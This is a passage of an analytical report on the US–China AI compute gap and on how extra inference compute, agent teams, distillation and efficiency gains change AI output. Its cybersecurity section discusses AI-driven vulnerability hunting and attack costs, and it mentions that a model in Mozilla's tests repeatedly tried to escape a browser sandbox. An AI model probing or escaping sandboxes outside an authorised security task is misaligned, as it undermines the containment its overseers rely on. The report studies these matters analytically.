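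A study that Epoch AI updated in September 2026 estimates that Nvidia will deliver more than 25 times as much compute as Huawei this year. It projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would thus make about four times as many chips, each between six and seven times as powerful on average. Even if Huawei reached the top of the study's uncertainty range and Nvidia the bottom, Huawei would produce only 6 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

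Comparing Nvidia with Huawei overstates how fast the compute gap between the United States and China is widening. Nvidia sells to customers all over the world, and American companies also buy chips from other designers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. China also imports chips and has other domestic producers. If China is still getting about 10 percent of new compute and the United States 78 percent, the United States is adding compute about 8 times as fast as China, not 25 times. A year at that rate would raise the ratio of American to Chinese stocks only from 7.2 to about 7.6.

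Anthropic also cites an estimate that if the United States tightens restrictions, a policy Anthropic favours, it will have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic attributes this only to "one study", so the assumptions are hard to assess. With an American share of 72 percent, a ratio of 11 would mean a Chinese share of about 6.5 percent. That is one possible outcome if China loses much of its foreign supply, but tighter rules would not remove the chips already in China, so the ratio would rise only as new American chips outnumbered those.

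### What limits Chinese production

China's factories cannot yet print transistors as densely as Taiwan's. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short wavelengths of light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines with longer wavelengths and print some layers in several passes, which is slower and produces more faulty chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

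Huawei can partly make up for low density by using more silicon per chip, but Nvidia is doing the same with denser silicon. Nvidia's B300 does 4-bit arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. In an earlier article, Epoch AI found that Chinese chips were catching up, with the gap between the leading chips falling from a factor of ten in 2018 to three. The two comparisons used different chips, so they don't show exactly how much the gap has widened since then. Huawei's own plans support the view that it is widening, since the Ascend 950 has less processing power than the 910C it replaces.

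Memory currently limits Chinese AI chip production more than lithography does. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. It thinks Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year, of which only 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on the stockpile or on smuggled parts.

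The study then asks what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, and breaks Nvidia's advantage into parts:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Processing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total processing power (the product of the two) | about 200 times | about 100 times |
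| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, accounts for most of the change in the first row. Industry forecasts show its monthly production of wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) for high-bandwidth memory rising from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. As memory becomes less scarce, Huawei's weak processors limit it more. Huawei would still make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. The last row matters more for inference, and Huawei gains faster there. Huawei's customers may also pay no more for bandwidth than Nvidia's customers do. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar, while the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic.

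### Huawei's plans

Huawei tries to compensate for its weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips so that any two can communicate at full speed. Huawei plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, though distant chips will have slower connections than neighbouring ones. This design may suit inference better than one would expect from its raw numbers, because an operator can spread the parts of a mixture-of-experts model over many weak chips, and the messages between them are very short. But Huawei has published too little about its network to show how well this will work, and larger systems don't increase the number of chips it can make. McGuire calculates that even in the aggressive case, Huawei could build only about 600 of these systems by 2027.

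In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, because small chips are much more likely to be free of defects. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips are usable, but with the same density of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would be. A stack needs two good layers, so about half of the phone stacks would work, but only 1 or 2 percent of the AI stacks. Huawei doesn't expect to use the technique in its AI chips until 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack denser layers in 2028.

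Some forecasts are more optimistic about China. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, far more than Huawei needs, since 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processors. If China solves its memory problem, it could increase production quickly. Analysts at Bernstein expect China's capacity to make AI chips to exceed its total demand by 2028, according to Forkast. But China could meet its own demand and still have far less compute than the United States, particularly if its companies have less money to spend. American cloud companies were investing about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, according to McGuire, who cites a Goldman Sachs projection of nine times by 2027.

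In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, up to 20 times its 2026 output but only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Imports could give China more compute sooner. McGuire estimated that buying 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could produce in any single year before 2028 or 2029.

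### Electricity

China can supply new data centres with electricity more easily than the United States can. As AI Futures Project points out, this does little for a country that is short of chips, because it needs power only for the chips it has. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. (SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.) At Horinger's rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts.

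Nvidia's chips are more efficient, but there are many more of them. If we assume for illustration that they need only a quarter as much power per H100-equivalent, the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes this year would need about 12 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of twelve large nuclear reactors. Most of these chips will go to the United States, so the country with the most compute is also more likely to run out of electricity. If American grids cannot connect data centres fast enough, some chips will stay in storage, and the gap in working compute will be smaller than the gap in sales.

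AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough power through 2028, but thinks China will be in a stronger position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s. It also expects China to make significant numbers of advanced chips by the early 2030s if American enforcement of export controls stays mediocre, and only by the late 2030s if the controls become strict and cover chipmaking equipment and components. A large American lead in compute until about 2028 is therefore fairly safe to assume, unless Washington allows much larger chip exports to China. After 2030, China may have better lithography, plenty of memory and spare electricity at the same time. The lead could then shrink within a few years, because most of the world's AI chips at any time are less than a year old.

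## Experiments on what extra inference compute buys

A country that has the same model as its rival but more compute can let the model work longer on each task, run it many times and keep the best result, or have many copies work together. Researchers have tested all three by holding the model fixed and varying the compute used to run it. Extra compute usually helps, but results on any single task improve far more slowly than compute grows.

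### Longer reasoning

Each step a reasoning model writes becomes part of the input for the next. With more tokens, it can split a problem into smaller parts and revisit its mistakes. An agent can also run the code it writes, read any error messages and try again. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares this to giving employees more time for each task instead of more years of training.

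Snell and colleagues published the best-known early results in 2024. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the pattern they found as

accuracy ≈ a × log(tokens) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Suppose that ten times as many tokens raise a model's accuracy from 40 to 50 percent. The next ten points then take another tenfold increase, or 100 times the original tokens. Charts of such results usually have a logarithmic axis for compute, which turns this steeply rising cost into a straight line, and Forethought warns that many readers misread them. The pattern also breaks down eventually. Beyond some budget the returns fall sharply, and a model that already has the right answer can reason its way to a wrong one.

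Models have since become much better at using large token budgets. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested frontier models with a wide range of token limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved scores by about 25 percent on two software benchmarks. Scores on a test of mathematics and academic knowledge rose by about 22 percent, with limits of up to 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

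AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so two models can look equal when tested with a small token budget and differ with a large one. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that, on two benchmarks for exploiting software flaws, Anthropic's Opus 5 came close to its stronger Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six. If a follower's model matches the leader's only on short tests, the leader gets more out of each extra chip as well as having more chips.

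Extra tokens do not reliably make up for a weaker model. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for laying out analog circuits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.748 with 11.2 million tokens per task. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 used three times as many tokens and scored 0.478.

### Repeated attempts

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a user can run it many times and keep an answer that works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 5 percent success rate, that chance is about 40 percent for 10 attempts and 99 percent for 100. But without a checker that can recognise success, the user can't tell which of the 100 answers are right, and on average only five are.

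What ten times as many attempts are worth depends on how hard the task is:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Follower, 10 attempts | Leader, 100 attempts | Leader's chance relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.6 times |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 1.0 times |

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults in real software. A DeepSeek coding model fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250 attempts at each. The record for a single attempt was then 43 percent.

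The model could fix some faults nearly every time and others almost never, and repeated attempts do little for either kind. The gain was therefore much smaller than if every fault had had the same 15.9 percent chance of being fixed, in which case 20 attempts would have fixed 97 percent of them. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often rose with the logarithm of the number of attempts. They also point out that these gains are directly usable only in fields like coding and formal proof, where software can verify the answers.

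All of these experiments concentrate compute on one problem at a time, but a country can spread its compute across many. In the 5 percent example, a leader with 100 attempts could make 10 at each of ten problems and expect to solve four. A follower with 10 attempts at one problem would expect to solve 0.4, so the leader's expected total is again ten times as high. Diminishing returns on a single task are therefore compatible with Heim's claim that ten times the compute provides ten times the AI employees, because employees can work on different things. His claim requires ten problems of similar value and a way to check the answers to each.

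Benchmarks provide little evidence about either condition. Their designers choose tasks that a program can score, but a person has to judge a legal opinion or a marketing plan, and reading 100 drafts would take that person 100 times as long as reading one. Settling the matter would require giving two otherwise identical economies the same models but different amounts of compute, and nobody can run that experiment.

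Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have no pass mark, only better and worse solutions. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two sides draw independent attempts at such a task from the same model, and one side draws ten times as many, that side has the better solution 10 times out of 11. This is because every attempt is equally likely to be the best, and the larger side made ten-elevenths of them.

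The margin of victory may be small, however. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the average score of the best of N attempts as roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N) for large N, when scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For small N, exact calculation puts the best of 10 attempts about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. A leader with ten times the attempts would nearly always win a contest for the single best design, but only by about one standard deviation. That margin is decisive if the winner takes everything, as with a patent, but may hardly matter if both designs are good enough to use.

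Liu and colleagues also compared starting new attempts with continuing existing ones. They gave four agent systems, among them Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems. At first, continuing a session often improved the solution faster than starting again would have, but by the largest budgets it was slower for all four systems. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions gave better results than one long session or ten short ones.

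On a programming contest problem, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents, which had levelled off within a day. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people learning about a problem as they work on it. If they are right, ten AI workers that don't keep learning are a poor substitute for one that does, at least on long projects.

### Agents working together

Agents in a team can divide the work and share what they find. But they also have to read one another's messages, and may duplicate work or build on another agent's error.

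In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how results change as more agents work together. Agents running GPT-5.6-sol had six hours to rebuild five large programs from scratch, without internet access, and were scored on the share of tests that each rebuilt program passed. The average was 19.3 percent for one agent, 20.7 percent for 8, 26.5 percent for 32 and 28.8 percent for 128. On one program, the document converter pandoc, they also tested 1,024 agents, which scored 55.1 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for 128 and 33.9 percent for one.

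Using 128 times as many agents raised the average score by about half and also saved time. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests by the half-hour check, while 32 agents took an hour and 8 agents took an hour and a half. A country with more compute could gain more from running more agents when it faces a deadline than when it can wait.

How a team of agents is organised can matter as much as its size. Wang and colleagues gave 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a small Chinese open-weight model, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks. On 10 of the tasks, ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 agents working alone. Their average advantage was 27 percent. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one, and on those tasks, enlarging a single team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score. Big groups tend to settle on one approach, and a single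 group gives the checker only one line of work to choose from.

The effect was largest on a task in formalising mathematics, where the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 55. At equal cost, the small model's teams also beat the frontier model GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks. This is more encouraging for a follower than the circuit benchmark was. With a good checker, many copies of a cheap model can sometimes make up for a gap in quality, though the leader can organise its agents in the same way.

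Other studies find that adding agents can make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63 percent, compared with 35 percent for a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. Teams generally stopped helping on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in results.

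These comparisons held total compute constant, so each agent in a team had less compute than the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) did the same and found that one agent matched or beat a team on questions that require combining several facts. Such studies show that coordination has overhead, but they can't show that additional compute is useless, since they didn't add any. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) comes closer, because in one comparison the team had two to three times as much compute as the single agent and got exactly the same score.

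The largest team of agents on record had about 10,000 members and worked on a mathematics question that had been open for some 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The agents took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

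This was not a controlled experiment. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that nobody tried the problem with a single agent, and that OpenAI's researchers moved agents and ideas between groups during the run. They also switched to a better version of the model partway through. A related problem about fluids without viscosity took fewer than 100 agents and about 50 hours, so 10,000 agents may have been more than the proof required.

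Even if the proof did require all of them, a follower could have supplied the compute. At Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day, OpenAI could have produced about 70 trillion tokens in 88 hours, and the proof used 0.2 percent of that. A developer with a tenth of the capacity would have needed 2 percent of its own output. The true share would be higher if the new model uses more compute per token than GPT-5, and the count excludes the compute used to read 2.7 million messages. Still, a rival could have obtained the compute much more easily than the model, which OpenAI had not released.

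### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the best strategic test case because attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws, and a program can often check whether an attack works. Researchers have also varied token budgets more systematically in cybersecurity than in any other field.

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate on AISI's tasks by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of those tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. In that example, each doubling adds between five and six points, so a tenfold advantage in tokens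 would add about 18 points.

AISI's later work measured the longest tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, with length counted in hours of skilled human work. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million, so a twentyfold increase in tokens allowed tasks seven times as long. If the relationship is smooth, a tenfold increase would allow tasks about four and a half times as long.

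Attempts on this scale are cheap. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average, and Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* cites an AISI figure of roughly $85 for a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network. A developer with capacity for 19 trillion tokens a day could make 190,000 of these 100-million-token attacks daily, and one with a tenth of that capacity could make 19,000. Both have far more capacity than they need to attack any one target of this difficulty.

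Better models also need less compute for a given attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrower test suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so extra compute could add almost nothing there. It still helps on harder targets, such as AISI's simulated networks, where AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

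The returns may be different for defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares model performance at different budgets on an offensive benchmark, Cybench, and a defensive one, BOTS v1. Success on Cybench rose with spending, though unevenly across models. Extra spending did not meaningfully improve scores on BOTS v1, where the highest score came from a model with lower spending than some others. These two benchmarks don't establish that compute favours attackers, because defenders can also search their own code for flaws, which is much the same work as attacking it.

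Mozilla did this with its Firefox browser in the case that Anthropic cites, and its security fixes in April 2026 rose to almost 20 times the 2025 monthly average. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how its engineers ran many copies of the model in parallel, each looking for flaws in one file. The model had to build a test case that reproduced the flaw, which served as the checker and weeded out false reports. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month. Mythos Preview found roughly 310 of them, including 271 fixed in a single release. People outside Mozilla reported 41, and Mozilla found the rest with other models and older methods.

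A good part of this increase came from the newer model. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced 112 reports in two weeks, and 22 of the bugs were security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). But Mozilla also improved its search software and ran more jobs at once during the same months, and it doesn't say how many tokens either model used. We therefore can't tell from the Firefox case how much of the gain came from volume.

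The number of flaws in a program determines whether more searching keeps helping or stops helping after a certain amount of work. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all". If so, searching Firefox is a threshold task, and a defender who finishes it leaves nothing for an attacker to find, however many chips the attacker has. Mozilla's engineers say they have not reached that point. New code can bring new flaws, so they plan to scan every change as developers make it, but the amount of scanning depends on how much code Mozilla writes.

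Crosley discusses the opposite view, in which the side that uses more tokens wins the security contest. This is plausible while both sides are still searching and the remaining flaws are hard to find, because ten times as many attempts help most then. It is less plausible once a defender has blocked a whole type of attack, because extra attempts don't help if none can succeed. In Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried to escape the browser's security sandbox by a route that an earlier design change had blocked.

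The amount of software that can be searched matters more for a whole country than for one browser, because banks, hospitals and power companies run thousands of different programs. A leading country with ten times the compute could search ten times as much software just as thoroughly. It would then have to fix the flaws it found, and the fixes for Firefox alone took code from more than 100 people.

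## What distillation and efficiency gains do to the cost of running models

Most of these experiments held the model fixed, but a follower that distils can choose a student smaller than its teacher and run more instances on the same chips. The claim that distillation leaves the compute advantage untouched is therefore too strong. How much distillation reduces the advantage depends on how small a student can be and still do the work, and on whether the leader shrinks its own models too.

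### How small a useful student can be

The best public data are still the scores of DeepSeek's R1 and the Qwen models distilled from it, which Epoch AI collected in April 2026. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, while the distilled models use all of theirs. Dividing 37 billion by a distilled model's total weights gives the number of tokens a busy chip can generate with that model in the time R1 would need for one.

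| Model | Weights used per token | Tokens per unit of compute (R1 = 1) | AIME (hard mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 1.2 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 2.6 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 5.3 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
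| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 25 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student uses almost as much compute per token as R1, although it stores about a twentieth as many weights. Its small size helps a company that owns a single server, because the model fits on one or two chips. It helps a country with a million chips much less, because large operators already spread each copy of R1 over many chips and many users.

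The 7B student generates five times as many tokens as R1 for the same compute. It scores less than five points below R1 on MATH but more than twenty points below it on each of the harder tests. The smallest student needs one twenty-fifth of R1's compute to run, but its 33.8 percent on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

A small student model can still be the better choice where software checks the answers. If its attempts are as long as R1's, the 7B student solves about 3.7 times as many AIME problems per unit of compute (5.3 × 55.5 / 79.8). A country with a large backlog of routine, checkable work should use the student for it, except on problems that the student almost never solves.

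Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, judging by how fast they run. Yet human voters who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. The mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks, so the vote mainly shows that people's everyday requests don't need the larger model.

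Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how the institute made it, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the gain from distillation. Training on fewer tokens costs less, but a model of the same size costs the same to run.

From this evidence, which it calls patchy, Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation could let a developer come very close to broad frontier ability with several times less compute. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of skills. But Epoch AI was asking whether developers with little compute can build competitive frontier models, so its estimate combines savings in training with savings in running. Only savings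 in running let a country run more instances. Judging by the R1 students and the mini models, those savings could be three- to fivefold for work that tolerates some loss of quality, and close to nothing for the hardest work.

### The effect on a tenfold gap

The gap in AI work depends on both sides' compute per task:

effective gap = (leader's compute / follower's compute) × (follower's compute per task / leader's compute per task)

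If the leader has ten times the compute and the follower needs a third as much per task, the effective gap is 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3. If value grows with the square root of the number of instances (a = 0.5 in the earlier model), this would reduce the leader's advantage in value from 3.2 times to 1.8. At the 9 to 1 compute ratio that Parrack uses, the effective gap is 3.

But the small model has to be able to do all of the work. Suppose it can do only a share s, measured by the compute the large model would need for it, and the follower uses the large model for the rest. The effective gap is then 10 × (1 − s + s/3). With s at 70 percent, the gap is 5.3, and with s at 50 percent, it is 6.7. Shrinking the small model further helps little, because the follower still needs the large model for the rest of the work. Even if the small model used no compute, a follower that could give it half the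 work would still face a gap of 5.

The leader can also use the same method. If it cuts its own compute per task to a third, the effective gap returns to 10, and if it cuts it by half, the gap is 6.7. The leader's companies already use the method routinely, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

Model owners are also better placed to distill their models than any outsider. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and its owner can train a student model on all of those probabilities, while a rival sees only the tokens the model chose. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained, which Epoch AI thinks would be hard to replicate through outside access. A rival may also have its account closed for querying a model too heavily, a risk the owner doesn't face.

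A follower could keep an edge by inventing new ways to save compute faster than the leader copies them. Its engineers have a reason to try because their compute is scarce, and a risky idea costs less to test when the training run is small. DeepSeek invented MLA, a form of attention that shrinks the stored record of a conversation. The size of that record limits how many agents fit on a chip. More recently, Z.AI, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.4 and says its new design lets a model with 750 billion parameters match models with 2 to 3 trillion, which would make it about three or four times smaller, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These are total parameters, though, and the saving in chip time depends on how many the model uses for each token.

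Epoch AI expects the leader to innovate at least as fast as its rivals. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some ideas, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute in larger training runs. OpenAI and Google produced the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. American laboratories also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. When a Chinese developer finds a new method, it often publishes it along with the model's weights, and American engineers can study both.

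So a threefold saving that the leader lacks is probably temporary. It could last only if American companies choose to run larger models because their customers pay for quality, while Chinese companies run smaller ones because they have to. The two countries would then be closer in the number of model instances they run than in the number of chips they have. But American companies could switch to smaller models whenever the number of instances mattered more than quality, while Chinese companies could not switch to larger ones without running fewer instances.

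### Falling prices and falling compute

People who doubt that compute will stay scarce often point to falling prices. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. If the compute needed for a fixed task fell that fast, having a tenth as many chips would delay the follower by only a few months.

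A price has several parts, however:

price per task = tokens per task × chip-seconds per token × cost of a chip-second × the seller's markup

Only the first two terms, tokens and chip-seconds, determine how many tasks a country can do with the chips it has. The other two can change while the chips do the same work. For example, the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 to $7.19 about three weeks later, according to an index that The Business Times quotes. Prices can also rise while models become more efficient. Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, raised its prices in February and March because it was short of chips.

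Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the price of a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models, much more slowly than Epoch AI's median. To reduce the effect of changing markups, they then looked only at open-weight models, which many competing companies can host. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found an improvement of about threefold a year. This comes closest to measuring how quickly the compute needed for a task is falling, but it still relies on prices because few companies disclose how much compute a task takes.

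If the compute needed for a fixed task falls threefold a year, it falls tenfold in about two years and one month. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could therefore do as much of today's AI work in early 2029 as the leader can do now, even if it bought no more chips. For a task whose difficulty never changes, such as translating a fixed archive, the leader is about two years ahead.

However, the work people want from AI changes. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told Caixin Global that agents need tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task. Moving one kind of work from a chatbot to an agent could therefore offset two to four years of efficiency gains at once.

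### Who gains when everyone becomes more efficient

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that a gain in training efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including those with the most compute, gets better performance from the compute they already have. Large investors in compute therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and keep a lead even while older abilities spread.

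Reasoning models fit this pattern. OpenAI released the first one, o1, and several laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. In biology, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, AlphaFold 2, built a copy called RoseTTAFold within seven months and with perhaps half the compute. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on the standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. In both cases the developer with more compute got there first, and the access effect followed quickly.

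The argument also applies to running models, but who benefits more depends on the task. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1, and a new method triples what each unit can do. They now have the equivalent of 30 and 3. The follower can now do a threshold task that used to take 2 units, so the leader is no longer the only one able to do it. On volume tasks, the leader still does ten times as much, and its lead has grown from 9 units of work to 27.

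Tasks where accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute fall in between. If ten times the compute adds ten percentage points, tripling efficiency adds about five points for each side, and a leader with ten times the follower's compute stays ten points ahead. The lead shrinks once the leader reaches the highest score possible on the test. Suppose that maximum is 90 percent, and the leader is at 88 and the follower at 78. After the same improvement, the leader is at 90 and the follower at about 83. After two more, both are at 90.

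Pilz, Heim and Brown are therefore right that efficiency gains don't by themselves erase a compute lead. But the lead matters less each year in any field where people eventually have all the AI work or accuracy they can use. The leader keeps its advantage only if demand for harder or longer work grows about as fast as efficiency. The move from chatbots to agents shows that demand has recently grown that fast.

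### The compute that distillation and reinforcement learning need

Training a model to copy another model's answers takes very little compute. Training on a token takes about six operations per weight, three times as many as generating one, because the developer also has to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training the 32B student on one pass through the 4 billion tokens of R1's answers therefore takes 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^9, or about 8 × 10^20 operations, which is about one five-thousandth of the compute that went into R1. A single H100 at 40 percent utilisation could do this in a little over three weeks.

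But the student model must already be capable. Alibaba had pre-trained it on 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as many as the distillation used. Copying also does not remove the need for research. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

The follower also saves little compute by having the teacher generate the answers. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that three Chinese companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. A large American developer could generate 400 billion tokens in half an hour at the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, and a developer with a tenth of that capacity would need five hours. The follower could easily spare the chips for this, but it lacks a model that could write answers as good, so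 it would have to find good solutions by trial and error.

That trial and error is reinforcement learning, and it consists largely of inference, because the model has to attempt each problem many times. Writing a token takes a third as many operations as training on it but uses chips much less efficiently. At the utilisation rates given earlier (about 10 percent for writing and 30 to 50 percent for training), writing the attempts takes between half and five-eighths of the chip time.

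The compute required rises steeply with the length of the task. Suppose a developer has a model attempt each of 100,000 problems 16 times. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 16 billion tokens, which a large developer can generate in minutes. At 10 million tokens per attempt, it is 16 trillion. OpenAI could have generated that many in about 20 hours at its 2025 capacity, but a developer with a tenth of that capacity would need more than eight days, with nothing left for customers. CNAS uses the same two lengths to argue that the value of using an American model as the grader probably differs greatly between short and long problems. Grading attempts that are millions of tokens long takes a lot of compute, and a follower that rents the grader uses the leader's chips for it.

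If the follower's models need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, as Epoch AI expects, the compute gap will affect their quality more as training moves to longer tasks. Inference compute would then limit both how many instances the follower can run and how good they are, and the follower would find it harder to match the leader's models by copying them.

### Accusations and countermeasures

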